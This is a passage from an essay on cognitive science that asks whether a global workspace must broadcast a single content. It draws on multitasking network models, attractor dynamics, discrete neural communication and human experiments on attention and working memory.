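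We can find how many tasks a network can perform at once by looking for the largest set of tasks that don't clash. Petri and colleagues trained 480 networks on 4 to 30 tasks each, and worked out which tasks clashed from how similar the network's internal activity was for each of them. The size of the largest clash-free set almost perfectly matched the largest number of tasks the network could perform together with 90 per cent accuracy.

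### How the limit grows with the size of the network

Feng and colleagues tested whether a larger network has more room for tasks that don't clash. They simulated networks that were meant to perform up to 1,000 tasks at once. Each task had its own control unit, and the network could switch on any number of these units without penalty, so any limit had to come from crosstalk. The researchers then searched for the settings that gave the best overall performance.

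Without overlap, the best policy was to run every task. In the main comparison, each task's input also connected to the outputs of 20 per cent of the tasks, and these connections carried conflicting information 75 per cent of the time. In a simple linear model, the best number to run rose from 7 in a network of 10 tasks to between 20 and 23 in a network of 1,000. In a second model, which accumulated evidence over time before each response, the best number stayed below 14. Running too many tasks was worse than running too few.

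The 20 per cent figure is plausible, since data on connections between areas of the macaque cortex give estimates of 15 and 23 per cent. But holding the percentage fixed probably explains some of the limit's slow growth, because each input then has more connections in a larger network. At 20 per cent overlap, each input has two extra connections in a network of 10 tasks and 200 in a network of 1,000. When Petri and colleagues instead held the average number of connections fixed, the largest clash-free set grew in proportion to the network.

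However, finding that set requires freedom to choose the tasks, and an animal usually has to deal with whatever comes up. Petri and colleagues calculated how many tasks from a random selection a network could perform together on average, and found that this number grew much more slowly than the network. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) proves that a related trade-off between the average number of connections and the capacity for multitasking holds for any network architecture. Some arrangements, including random-like networks with few connections in any one neighbourhood, do better than others.

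*Cognitive Crossroads*, the Association for Psychological Science's profile of Jonathan Cohen's work, compares clashing tasks to roads that cross. Musslick and Cohen's explanation for why the brain doesn't build overpasses is that separate routes for the tasks take longer to learn. A network that already represents words can reuse those units to quickly learn to point according to words, and what it learns about words in one task can help with others. With enough practice on two tasks together, their representations can separate, which may be why skilled drivers can talk while driving.

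### What the multitasking results imply for a broadcast

Musslick and Cohen's review contains a good argument for applying these results to a workspace. The more general a representation is, the more tasks can use it, and the more opportunities there are for conflict. A broadcast that reaches nearly every process is about as general as a representation can be, so we might expect it to need the strictest control.

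But the simulations don't produce a limit of one task. With Feng and colleagues' settings, the limit was about 10 to 30, which they acknowledge is more than people manage. They suggest that more complex tasks and networks would lower it. They may be right, but the limit would still depend on the amount of overlap and conflict, so some networks would be limited to one task at a time and others wouldn't.

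The models also share an assumption with premise 2. Musslick and Cohen treat a group of closely connected units as able to represent only one item at a time, so two tasks that need different items from the group must interfere. But networks that tag their contents can hold several items in the same units and recover each one. The multitasking results therefore give premise 3 little support that is independent of premise 2, except at the outputs, where a mouth can produce only one word at a time whatever code the brain uses.

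Petri and colleagues' rule is also too strict for a broadcast because it treats any two tasks that share an input as clashing, and all the receivers of a broadcast share one. But reading "green" aloud and pointing according to it both need the word units to represent "green", so neither has to interfere with the other. Receivers of the same broadcast interfere with each other only if they need it to carry different things and it can't carry both.

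### Choosing later

The need for coordinated action suggests that receivers whose actions have to fit together must make the same choice among rival contents when they act. This is a much weaker claim than that the broadcast must have a single content. Receivers don't need to make a common choice between compatible contents, such as a red cup and the sound of a bell.

Even rival contents could stay in the broadcast if selection came later, as in Musslick and Cohen's 2019 networks. Each type of response there has its own competition, where units for the possible responses accumulate evidence and inhibit one another until one reaches a threshold. The network can produce only one word and one hand movement, but it doesn't need a single winner for both.

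The walker's legs, trunk and arms all have to go round the same side of the obstacle, so separate competitions would not be enough. A late selector could choose "left" once and send that choice to everything that moves the body. Memory could still store both routes, and planning could keep the right-hand one in reserve in case the left was blocked.

The late selector resembles a workspace because it picks one content and sends it to many receivers, so a defender of the single winner could object that it is just another workspace. But it sends that content only to the processes that move the body, while the wider broadcast still carries both routes. We could distinguish the two designs by checking whether processes such as memory can still use the losing route after the person has committed to the other. Dual-task experiments provide evidence about where people make such choices, though a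 delayed response doesn't by itself show that the losing content has left the workspace.

### A common subject for thought

A defender's better reply is that planning, memory and speech also have to work together, even when the body is still. Suppose someone finds a mushroom and a berry and wonders which is safe to eat. Memory retrieves "poisonous" for the mushroom while planning is processing the berry. If the answer doesn't indicate which food it is about, the person may throw away the berry and eat the mushroom. If only the mushroom were broadcast, every answer would be about the mushroom, provided it arrived before the broadcast changed.

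Selection for action can cover such cases if thinking counts as acting. In Wu's example, a person who wants to recall the capital of Germany has to draw on what they know about Germany rather than France. Wu's later post *Movements of Mind. Post 2* likewise treats keeping something in memory as a way of selecting it to guide action.

Labels would also solve the problem of the mushroom and the berry. If memory returned "mushroom: poisonous", planning could consider both foods without confusing them. This again requires binding, now between each process's answer and the thing it is about. Every process has to label its own answer correctly and read the labels on the other processes' answers. A single subject avoids that work, which may be an advantage when many processes contribute.

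A common subject can include more than one content. The question "Which of these can I eat?" covers both the mushroom and the berry, which are two contents by the independence test because the person could forget the berry and keep thinking about the mushroom. If the broadcast could hold only one of them, the person would have to store the verdict on the mushroom, switch to the berry, and then recall the first verdict to compare the two.

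## What settling on one content gains and what it loses

Premise 4 is that a content must hold steady through several steps before a system can use it, and that a mixture does not hold steady. Whether a mixture holds steady depends on how the workspace's units are connected, and an example with two units is enough to show why.

### How a network settles

An *attractor* is a state to which a network returns after a small disturbance, like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a hollow. An attractor's *basin* is the set of states from which the network reaches it. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) treat reportable contents as attractors and point out that basins cannot overlap, so every state belongs to at most one. A system can therefore give each attractor a short label, such as a name, store the label instead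 of the whole pattern, and later use it to recover the pattern.

Suppose one unit stands for "dog" and another for "wolf", with activities x₁ and x₂. Each unit receives evidence from the senses (I₁ or I₂), excites itself with strength a and inhibits the other with strength b:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + f(I₁ + a·x₁ − b·x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + f(I₂ + a·x₂ − b·x₁)

The function f turns negative numbers into 0, cuts off anything above 1 and leaves the rest alone. While neither cut-off applies, we can subtract the second equation from the first to see what happens to the difference between the units, d = x₁ − x₂:

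dd/dt = (a + b − 1)·d + (I₁ − I₂)

If a + b is less than 1, the difference levels off at (I₁ − I₂)/(1 − a − b) and both units can stay active. If a + b is more than 1, the difference keeps growing until it reaches a cut-off, which can leave one unit active and the other silent. The table shows both outcomes for a self-excitation of 0.5. The evidence first favours "dog" by 0.38 to 0.32, then becomes equal at 0.35 each.

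| Inhibition (b) | Dog and wolf at first | Dog and wolf after the evidence becomes equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 and 0 | 0.70 and 0 |

With weak inhibition, the mixture is also an attractor. If something briefly pushes the activities away from 0.60 and 0.40, they return to those values. So a mixture is unstable only in networks with enough inhibition and self-excitation.

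But the mixture is much more sensitive to errors in the evidence. A change of 0.03 in each input is enough to erase the dog's lead. In the network with strong inhibition, the same change slightly weakens "dog" without changing which content has won.

This resistance can also preserve a mistake. Once "dog" has won on an input of 0.38, the evidence for a wolf has to exceed 0.76 before the wolf unit becomes active. If "wolf" had won first, it would remain the winner even though the evidence now favoured a dog.

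With more than two options, a simple network in which the units collecting evidence for each option inhibit one another still comes close to the best possible performance, according to the Drugowitsch Lab at Harvard. With some added noise, the network also reproduces several irrational habits. For example, a new option can make people more likely to choose one of the old ones.

### Restoring a message at every step

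The main gain from settling is error correction. Suppose a message is either 0 or 1 and passes through 25 relays, each of which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the relays pass on whatever they receive, the noise builds up to a standard deviation of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. A receiver that counts anything above 0.5 as a 1 will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time.

If each relay first rounds the message to 0 or 1, the message changes only if the noise at a single relay exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. Over all 25 relays, this happens about 7 times in a million. A network with two attractors does the same job as one of these relays.

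The gain depends on the number of steps. A broadcast that goes straight from the workspace to its receivers is like a single relay, where the error rate is about 3 in 10 million even without restoration. Restoration matters more when a content passes through the workspace repeatedly, as in mental arithmetic, where each step starts from the result of the last.

Restoration also works only if the permitted values are far apart compared with the noise. If the relays tried to preserve eleven levels (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), each relay would change a middle level to another about 62 per cent of the time. With only 0 and 1, however, the first relay rounds a probability of 0.9 to 1, which removes the uncertainty.

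A sender can avoid this choice by using several lines, each carrying a 0 or a 1. Four lines can distinguish 16 levels, and over 25 relays at least one line goes wrong only about 29 times in a million. The extra lines could just as well carry other contents. Error correction is therefore a reason for a workspace to use a discrete code, although the code needs more units, but it doesn't require the workspace to carry only one content.

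### Does settling help a network think?

Mathis and Mozer, in *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, tested premise 4 almost directly. They trained a network to add two-digit numbers in three steps. For 48 + 62, it had to write 0 and carry 1, then write 1 and carry 1, and finally write 1. Each step's output became the next step's input. A cleanup stage pushed each of five slots (three for result digits and two for carried digits) towards a single digit or a blank.

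The network solved more new problems with cleanup than without it, however many problems it had trained on. A network could in principle have learned to add perfectly without cleanup. In practice, the network's answers at each step were often slightly wrong but still in the right basin, so the cleanup stage could correct them before the errors built up.

In another simulation, Mathis and Mozer trained a network on two sequences with the same beginning, ABCD and AEFG. When they presented A, both B and E became partly active. With cleanup, the network settled on B and completed the first sequence. Without cleanup, the sequences blended and the activity degenerated into a state that belonged to neither.

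Their third simulation connected two modules and tested whether the first could make the second change state. The first module succeeded when it held one clear state for 50 time steps. It failed when it held that state for only 30, and when it held a mixture of two states for longer. This supports premise 4 well, since neither a short-lived content nor a blend affected the second module enough to change its state.

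But in *A Biologically Plausible Account of the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, St. Clair and Noelle (2010) trained the second module only on single clear states, so a mixture was unfamiliar to it. The networks in DataMUX could use mixtures because they had been trained on them. St. Clair and Noelle also describe their attractor model as hand-wired and abstract. Their simulations show that settling can help a chain of steps, particularly when the receivers have been trained on clean inputs, but they don't show that every receiver needs clean inputs.

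### Discrete messages between modules

Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, tested a similar idea in larger networks that learned their own codes. Modules in a network usually exchange vectors whose numbers can take any value. The researchers cut each vector into segments and replaced every segment with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, learned along with the task. This limits the number of possible messages, but it can still be very large. With 15 segments and 30 entries, there are more than 10²².

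One test used transformers that answered questions about coloured shapes in a picture. Each question concerned one, two or three objects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Message | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 97.8 | 76.0 | 57.3 |
| 1 segment | 98.5 | 80.5 | 58.5 |
| 8 segments | 98.8 | 88.0 | 62.7 |
| 16 segments | 98.0 | 84.0 | 61.3 |

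Discrete messages helped most with questions about two objects, where messages of eight segments raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. Messages of one segment, limited to a single codebook entry, raised average accuracy less and gave much more variable results. These results don't support restricting a message to one symbol, but a message of eight segments could still have a single content, since all eight might describe one object.

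The researchers also tested networks that predicted movement in eight Atari games, using different starting points in the games than in training. Average scores rose in all eight games, from 0.14 to 0.30 in *Pong* but only from 0.87 to 0.88 in *Double Dunk*. The researchers describe six improvements as statistically significant, although only five of the reported p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

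Their explanation for the robustness is the same as in the relay example. Noise doesn't change the message if the segment stays closest to the same codebook entry, but larger noise can replace one entry with another. They also proved that an upper limit on a certain kind of error includes a term for noise when messages are continuous but not when they are discrete.

Where the network made its messages discrete also mattered. In the networks that predicted movement, each module received the sum of several messages, and performance was significantly worse when the researchers discretised the separate states feeding into this communication than when they discretised the sum. In the transformers, they discretised only what attention collected in the last two layers, and the network added the result to a residual stream that remained continuous. So these networks gained from discrete messages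 while keeping a continuous path alongside them. The researchers acknowledge that discrete messages can limit what a network can compute, and they suggest combining discrete and continuous messages.

### Several contents can be stable at once

Even if a workspace needs stable contents, it can hold more than one at once, as the two-unit model shows with different numbers. Suppose self-excitation is 1.5 and each unit has a constant input of −0.1, which keeps it off until something activates it. With inhibition of 1, the stable states are "dog" alone, "wolf" alone and neither. With inhibition of 0.1, both together are also stable, because each unit excites itself enough to stay at the upper cut-off of 1. After a brief input to each unit, both contents would stay active without further evidence.

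A whole network can also be at one attractor while holding several contents. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sussillo and Barak (2013) trained a network to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The network developed eight attractors, one for each combination. It was near only one of them at a time, but that single stable state held three contents by the independence test, because a new signal could change one channel's value without changing the other two.

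Similarly, each of the addition network's five slots had its own competition, so the network could hold a stable result digit and a stable carried digit at the same time. Inhibition within each slot prevented a digit from being half 3 and half 7, but the slots did not need to inhibit each other. In the equivalent workspace, rivals such as "dog" and "wolf" would compete with each other but not with the sound of a bell.

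Settling on one content needn't remove every graded detail. Ji and colleagues note that a network can have separate attractors along some dimensions and vary continuously along others. The identity of an animal could then be all-or-none while its apparent distance changed smoothly. If brain responses to a barely visible stimulus fell into two groups, that would show that some of the content had settled, but the rest could still vary continuously.

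### The price of certainty

When a network settles, every starting point in a basin leads to the same result, so the result doesn't show how close the contest was. This loss can be small. Ji and colleagues report that groups of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice jump between a few distinct patterns of activity. A classifier could identify sounds 86.2 per cent of the time from these patterns and 87.3 per cent of the time from the full activity. But identifying a sound requires only the most likely answer. Many decisions also depend on how likely the alternatives are, such as how to respond to the animal that was probably a dog but might be a wolf.

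Suppose someone finds a berry that is edible with probability 0.9 and poisonous with probability 0.1. Eating an edible berry is worth +1, eating a poisonous one is worth −20, and leaving it is worth 0. If the workspace broadcasts only "edible", the process that controls eating treats this as certain, and the person eats the berry. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. If the process had access to the probabilities, the person would leave the berry and get 0.

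A less probable content can win. In the Conscious Turing Machine, a chunk's chance of winning depends on its importance. If processors scored each possibility by its probability multiplied by its stakes, "edible" would score 0.9 and "poisonous" would score 2, so "poisonous" would win about 69 per cent of the time. This would protect the person more often. But memory would receive the same broadcast and might store as a fact that the berry is poisonous, when it is probably edible.

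The system could also broadcast different contents in turn. Dehaene has proposed that the brain unconsciously computes a distribution over possible interpretations, and that conscious perception draws one sample from it. An attractor network can draw such samples. Ji and colleagues explain that if a network starts near the boundary between two basins, noise can push it into either one, with probabilities that depend on how close it is to the boundary.

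A single sample would hardly help with the berry. It would be "edible" 90 per cent of the time, and acting on it would give an expected loss of 0.99. If the person instead waits for ten independent samples and eats only if all ten are "edible", the probability of eating falls to 35 per cent and the expected loss to 0.38. For a berry that is 99 per cent likely to be edible, the same rule gives an expected gain of 0.71, compared with 0.79 for eating it at once.

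Baars and colleagues suggest that each broadcast takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, so ten samples would take one or two seconds. A system with that much time could recover much of the lost information from a series of single winners, if a receiver kept count of them and the distribution persisted outside the workspace. The samples would also have to be independent, which conflicts with the reason for settling, because the more strongly a winner sustains itself, the more likely it is to be the next sample too.

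### Does perception draw samples?

The best-known evidence for sampling comes from Vul, Hanus and Kanwisher (2009). Block (2018) describes their experiment in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* People saw 26 letters one at a time, each for 20 milliseconds with 47 milliseconds in between. A circle surrounded one letter, and people made several guesses about which one it was. Vul and colleagues interpreted the guesses as all-or-none samples from a graded distribution present in that single perception.

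If they were right, people could sample the distribution again, so the first sample did not erase it. But an all-or-none answer is partly a result of the task, which asks for one letter at a time. Even a person who saw a blend of letters would have to name one.

The philosopher Block has a more general objection. Neurons that respond most strongly to vertical movement also respond to many other directions, and some theorists treat such activity as representing a probability for each direction. Yet an object that moves vertically in plain view doesn't look at all as if it were moving sideways. Block argues that if we perceived many samples from these probabilities at once, we should see many directions, and if we perceived one random sample, we should often see the wrong direction. Block also points out that vertical things look vertical even when nobody has asked about them, whereas standard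 sampling models describe how people answer a question.

This objection is strong against a theory that samples from one neuron's response, but weaker if the theory first combines the responses of many neurons. If single neurons gave independent estimates with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the average of 10,000 of them would have a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, and a random sample from that distribution would look almost exactly vertical. Block replies that scientists can do this calculation when they decode a population of neurons, but that nobody has found a mechanism that does it for the perceiver.

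Block prefers an account in which the possible percepts compete, and suggests that this competition broke down in the letter experiment. The competition could take place in the visual areas, before anything reaches the workspace. Even a workspace that could broadcast a blend might then receive only one direction, so the fact that a vertical line looks definitely vertical is poor evidence about the format of the broadcast.

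The graded evidence, including evidence for contents that were not broadcast, may also remain available to correct the winner. Mashour and colleagues suggest combining the neuronal theory with Bayesian inference, so that the workspace holds a compressed model of the world and broadcasts the model's predictions. Sensory areas send back the differences between these predictions and what they detect, which the workspace can use to revise the model.

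### How much people keep

Yeon and Rahnev (2020) measured how much graded information is left by the time people make a deliberate decision, in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*. In their first experiment, people saw 49 circles in four colours for half a second and had to find the most common colour, which had 16 circles while the others had 11 each. Sometimes people chose from all four colours, and sometimes from only two, which were shown after the circles had gone.

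The researchers used people's choices among four colours to estimate how strongly each colour registered, then predicted their choices between two. If people kept the strengths of all four colours, they could compare the two options. If they kept only the winning colour and its strength, they would have to guess whenever that colour was not one of the options.

The second and third experiments used six symbols, and the fourth used three sets of dots moving in different directions. In the third experiment, people who chose the wrong symbol sometimes got a second guess. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with the predictions.

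| Task | People's accuracy | Prediction if they kept all the strengths | Prediction if they kept the winner and its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four colours | 78.0 | 84.2 | 79.7 |
| Two of six symbols | 71.6 | 77.5 | 70.1 |
| Second guess among symbols | 29.6 | 40.9 | 20.0 or 33.3 |
| Two of three directions | 83.7 | 85.9 | 83.1 |

People did about 2 to 11 percentage points worse than they would have with the full distribution. A model in which they kept only the strength of the winning option fitted better than models in which they kept the strengths of the top two or three. These results are good evidence that deliberate decisions lose most of the graded information, even when it would be useful.

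Yeon and Rahnev's results are weaker evidence for a single content. Their prediction of 33.3 per cent for second guesses assumes that people could remember another symbol from the display, chosen at random. After a wrong first answer, 14 of the 42 symbols that didn't match it were the right one. But a person who remembers a losing symbol has kept more than the winner. Yeon and Rahnev also accept that people knew which four colours were present, and that they saw three surfaces of dots sliding over one another. People seem to have lost information about how strongly each loser had registered.

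Yeon and Rahnev suggest either that decision circuits have less capacity because they must handle many kinds of feature, or that detailed information fades before people can use it. Limited capacity would fit premise 2 in a narrow channel, and fading would fit premise 4. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Yeon and Rahnev also say that automatic processes may use the full distribution, so the loss may apply only to flexible decisions, which a workspace is supposed to support.

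### A winner with a confidence value

Yeon and Rahnev's model suggests a compromise, in which the workspace broadcasts the winner with a number for how certain it is. In the berry example, the message would be "edible, 0.9". The process that controls eating could work out that there is a 0.1 chance the berry is poisonous, and leave it.

Broadcasting the winner with a confidence value makes the broadcast partly graded. When there are only two options, "edible, 0.9" contains the same information as a blend with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Which content won is still all-or-none, but receivers can work out the loser's strength from the confidence value. Dehaene and Naccache already accept that a content's intensity varies, but graded confidence is a further concession because confidence can differ from intensity, as when a loud voice is hard to identify.

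A defender could reply that a different process handles confidence. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, distinguish the selection of information for broadcast from the self-monitoring that produces a sense of certainty or error. This keeps the selected content discrete, but the process that controls eating still needs the confidence value. If many receivers need that value, it has to travel through the workspace or through a second channel that reaches as many receivers.

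Alternatively, the winning content could itself be about a probability. Block distinguishes representing something as red with a probability of 0.7 from representing that there is a 0.7 probability of its being red. Content of the second kind, such as "There is a 10 per cent chance that this berry is poisonous", can win the competition, persist, and reach every receiver in the same form. The broadcast would then have a single winner with no separate probability attached, although only receivers that could process statements about probability could use it.

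Human confidence may also depend on more than the winner's strength. In *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (Li and Ma, 2020), people chose among three options. Their confidence depended on how far the best option was ahead of the second best, not just on the probability that the best was correct. Some process must therefore have had access to the second-best option, even if it passed on only one number.

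That number can also mislead. Zheng, Haddara and Rahnev (2025), in *Confidence increases with number of alternatives in a digit categorization task*, found that people were more confident when they had more options, even though their accuracy was the same. A receiver that treated their confidence as the probability of being right would misjudge the risk of error unless it also knew how many options they had.

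With three or more options, even an accurate confidence value may not be enough. Suppose the message is "bilberry, 0.9", and a bilberry is worth +1. If the only alternative is a harmless berry with no food value, eating has an expected value of 0.9. If the alternative is deadly nightshade, worth −20, the expected value is −1.1. The correct choice depends on what the other berry might be, so the broadcast has to include information about a losing content as well as the winner.

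## How many contents the human workspace holds

Neuroscientists got the idea of a single winning content from observing people, so the evidence for it should be strongest in humans. Experiments in which people do two things at once support it, but memory experiments seem to contradict it.

### Two tasks in quick succession

When two signals that need separate responses arrive within about half a second of each other, people respond to the first at normal speed and to the second late. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, it can last half a second or more, which would add about 7 metres to the braking distance of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. In a related effect, the *attentional blink*, people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of letters or pictures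 often miss the second if it comes within about half a second of the first.

In *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2011) tested whether both effects have the same cause. People heard a tone and pressed a button to show whether it was high or low. They then pressed a button to show whether a letter was Y or Z. The letter appeared 100, 200, 400 or 900 milliseconds after the tone, among 12 other letters in a stream that changed every 100 milliseconds. With identical stimuli, people sometimes responded to the letter late and sometimes did not respond at all.

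At the two shortest intervals, people responded to the letter at about the same point in the trial, so when it appeared 100 milliseconds earlier, they took about 100 milliseconds longer to respond. They also missed more letters when they were slow to respond to the tone.

The researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in ten of the participants. For about the first 350 milliseconds after the letter, activity had its normal timing, whatever the person was doing about the tone. Even when people missed the letter, activity at about 270 milliseconds distinguished it from the other letters in the stream. Subsequent activity, which spread through parietal and then frontal cortex, was delayed when the response was delayed and almost disappeared when the person missed the letter. Marti and colleagues conclude that the letter waits in a sensory store while the tone occupies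 the workspace, and that it fades if the wait is too long.

This is good evidence for singularity. If each task needs 300 milliseconds of central processing and the tasks take turns, the second starts late but still takes 300 milliseconds. If they share the capacity equally, each takes 600 milliseconds. In the experiment, the late activity for the letter was delayed but did not last significantly longer, and the letter did not slow the response to the tone. However, the researchers had told people to respond to the tone first, so a system that can share its capacity might have given all of it to the tone. In a training study by the same group, more than 10,000 practice trials shortened the central stage but did not remove the wait. Other training studies have had conflicting results.

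### Is the limit only in choosing responses?

*The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* describes the best-known alternative explanation, in which perception and movement mostly run in parallel but people can choose only one response at a time. The tone and the letter could then both be in the workspace at once, and the limit would be in a later stage that selects responses.

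Several findings suggest that the limit also affects earlier processing. Marti and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed a second target even though they only had to perceive the first one, not respond to it quickly. In another of their experiments, people who responded late to a second signal also mistakenly judged that it had appeared near the end of the first task. This suggests that the signal became available late for judgement as well as for pressing a button.

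The evidence about meaning is less consistent. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* finds that the blink suppresses the N400, a brain response to meaning, for pictures of scenes. It also describes an experiment by Lien and colleagues in which people responded to a tone with a foot and to a word by hand. The N400 to the word was smaller and later when the word followed the tone closely. But Marti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the N400 survived the blink. It's therefore unclear how much processing happens before the bottleneck. Still, the blink occurs even without a speeded first response, so it's hard to attribute the whole limit to response selection.

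The attentional blink also has an exception that is hard to explain if the workspace admits only one content at a time. When the second target immediately follows the first, people often report both. On the one-content view, they should miss the second target most often at this shortest interval. Defenders of the view can say that the two targets enter together as one content, but they need evidence for this beyond the fact that people report both.

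Two contents that arrive at the same time are a simpler case. In *Simultaneous cortical responses to multiple written words* (2026), people were less likely to detect both words when they appeared together than when they appeared one after the other. Yet activity in reading and language areas rose steadily as the number of words increased from zero to one to two. The researchers ruled out unlimited parallel processing, but could not tell whether people processed both words at once with limited capacity or one at a time.

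### Identical sounds, two kinds of response

In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021), Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues tested discreteness by playing French vowels to 20 people in continuous noise. They ran 160 trials at each of five loudness levels around the threshold of hearing, plus trials with noise alone. After each trial, people identified the vowel and rated how well they had heard it. Near the threshold, the ratings formed two clusters, one around zero and the other above the middle of the scale.

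Average brain activity can't show whether a response is all-or-none. A response of 5 on every trial has the same average as a response of 0 on half the trials and 10 on the rest. So the researchers measured how much the response to the same sound varied from trial to trial. For about the first 250 milliseconds, activity varied around a single level that rose with the strength of the sound. From then until about 700 milliseconds, a sound near the threshold produced high activity on some trials and low activity on others.

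On trials where people reported hearing nothing, this later activity stayed at about the level for noise alone, however strong the vowel was. On trials where they heard the vowel, activity increased with its strength. This fits a content that is either present or absent, but can vary in strength when present.

The same people also listened to the vowels while doing unrelated tasks, without having to report them. Their brain responses again formed two groups, so the jump does not come only from having to decide about the sound. The researchers could also use these responses to predict, better than chance, whether people would choose "the sound" when asked what was on their mind.

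These results strongly support discreteness for faint sounds. The late activity lasted several hundred milliseconds, which is some evidence of stability. The experiment didn't test singularity, because it never presented two vowels together.

It also raises a problem for uniformity. When people had no task involving the sounds, the response disappeared from the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. Sergent and colleagues suggest that a content can circulate in a smaller network, a "global playground", which decision-making areas join when there is a task. The reach of the broadcast would then depend on what the person was doing. They also accept that the activity without a task may have been confined to the temporal lobes, in which case it might not have been a broadcast.

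### Awareness by degrees

In other experiments, people report intermediate degrees of awareness. Researchers often ask people to rate a briefly flashed shape on a four-point scale: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image or a clear image. People do use the middle ratings. The pattern also depends on the task. In 2013 Windey, Gevers and Cleeremans flashed coloured digits and found that visibility rose gradually when people judged the colour, but more abruptly when they judged the digit's numerical value.

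A defender of discreteness can reply that a single content can vary in strength or detail. A glimpse of "something red" has less detail than a clear view of a red 7, but it may enter the workspace just as suddenly. Several sudden entries can also look like a gradual one. If a digit has four features and each either enters the workspace or doesn't, the digit's visibility can take five levels, and the average over many trials will look smooth.

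The second version of this reply keeps the claim that contents are discrete but gives up the claim that the workspace holds only one. If the colour can enter without the shape, and the shape without the colour, they are separate contents by the independence test. To keep both claims, a defender has to say that the features enter together and only their strength or precision varies.

### Mixed images in binocular rivalry

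In binocular rivalry, the two pictures usually alternate, but many people also report mixtures. They may see patches of one picture beside patches of the other, or both pictures superimposed, like a double exposure.

Each place in a patchwork shows only one of the pictures, so the competition still produces a winner there. But the patches can change separately, which makes them several contents. This is evidence against a single competition between whole pictures, and it fits a workspace in which only rivals inhibit each other.

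A superimposed image is closer to a blend, but it could still be one consistent content, such as a transparent picture in front of another. The competition may also take place in the visual areas, in which case the workspace would receive an image that is already mixed. Mashour and colleagues report that neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys encode the current percept during rivalry, even when the animals only watch. Similar recordings could test whether these neurons encode both pictures during a mixture, and whether areas that control memory or action can use both.

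### Several items in working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep ready for use for a few seconds. The usual estimate of its capacity, which Dehaene and Naccache accept, is three or four items. If everything in working memory is in the workspace, then the workspace can hold several contents at once and so lacks singularity.

Psychologists disagree about how much of working memory has a special status. Nelson Cowan holds that the focus of attention can contain about four *chunks* (groups of items that people remember as units), while Brian McElree limits it to one. Oberauer (2013) describes both views in *The focus of attention in working memory* and combines them, with a region of about four directly accessible chunks and a narrower focus within it. The disagreement about the workspace is similar, because a person may have ready access to four things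 while broadcasting only one.

*Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, including Dehaene, 2022) examined how a brain stores several items at once. Two monkeys saw two or three dots in turn, each at one of six positions on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, they had to look at the same positions in the same order. During the task, the researchers recorded a total of 5,325 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, in separate groups, with a method that makes active neurons glow.

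During the delay, the neurons held the first, second and third positions in the sequence in separate two-dimensional subspaces of their activity. These subspaces were nearly at right angles, and the overall activity was close to the sum of the activity in each. In one monkey, each subspace involved about a third of the neurons, and these groups overlapped considerably. Xie and colleagues compare this code to Smolensky's products of features and roles, with an item's place in the sequence as its role.

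The sets still overlapped, more for neighbouring places than for distant ones. The monkeys most often confused the order of neighbouring items, as we would expect from crosstalk. The second monkey showed a similar pattern for two items, but a less clear one for three.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*, showed that when monkeys had to sort sequences, activity in the separate sets of directions predicted their behaviour on single trials. The prefrontal cortex can therefore hold several separately usable contents in one population of neurons. This is strong evidence against the first half of the garbling argument, that one population can't carry several readable contents, but it doesn't show that the monkeys broadcast all the contents at once.

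### Chunks, storage and alternation

One way defenders can try to reconcile these results with singularity is to say that the items form a single chunk. People do group items, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) asks whether capacity is four, seven, or depends on what we count. But grouping doesn't usually reduce the number to one. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who were prevented from rehearsing recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. Grouping let them remember about six words instead of three, but they still held about three separate units.

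Another reply is that the remaining items are stored outside the workspace. Mashour and colleagues propose that only the attended item is broadcast, while the others persist as weaker local activity or as temporary changes in the connections between neurons. They cite experiments in which a stored item became active again when people had to transform it, for example by rotating it mentally.

A classic experiment by George Sperling shows that available information can exceed what people can report. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) explains that people who briefly see an array of letters can report only three to five of them. But if a cue after the array vanishes indicates which row to report, they can name most of that row, whichever row it is. If someone can report three of the four letters in any of three rows, about nine letters must have been available just before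 the cue. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (2025) describes the usual explanation, a large visual store that lasts a few hundred milliseconds. Most of those letters could be ready for selection without being in the workspace.

Xie and colleagues' results fit the storage reply reasonably well. A decoder trained on activity during the delay did not work when the monkeys first saw the positions or when they looked at them again. The prefrontal cortex may therefore store items in one format and use them in another. But it would be circular to say that an item is in storage just because another item is in the workspace. We need evidence that the stored item can't influence most receivers until something retrieves it.

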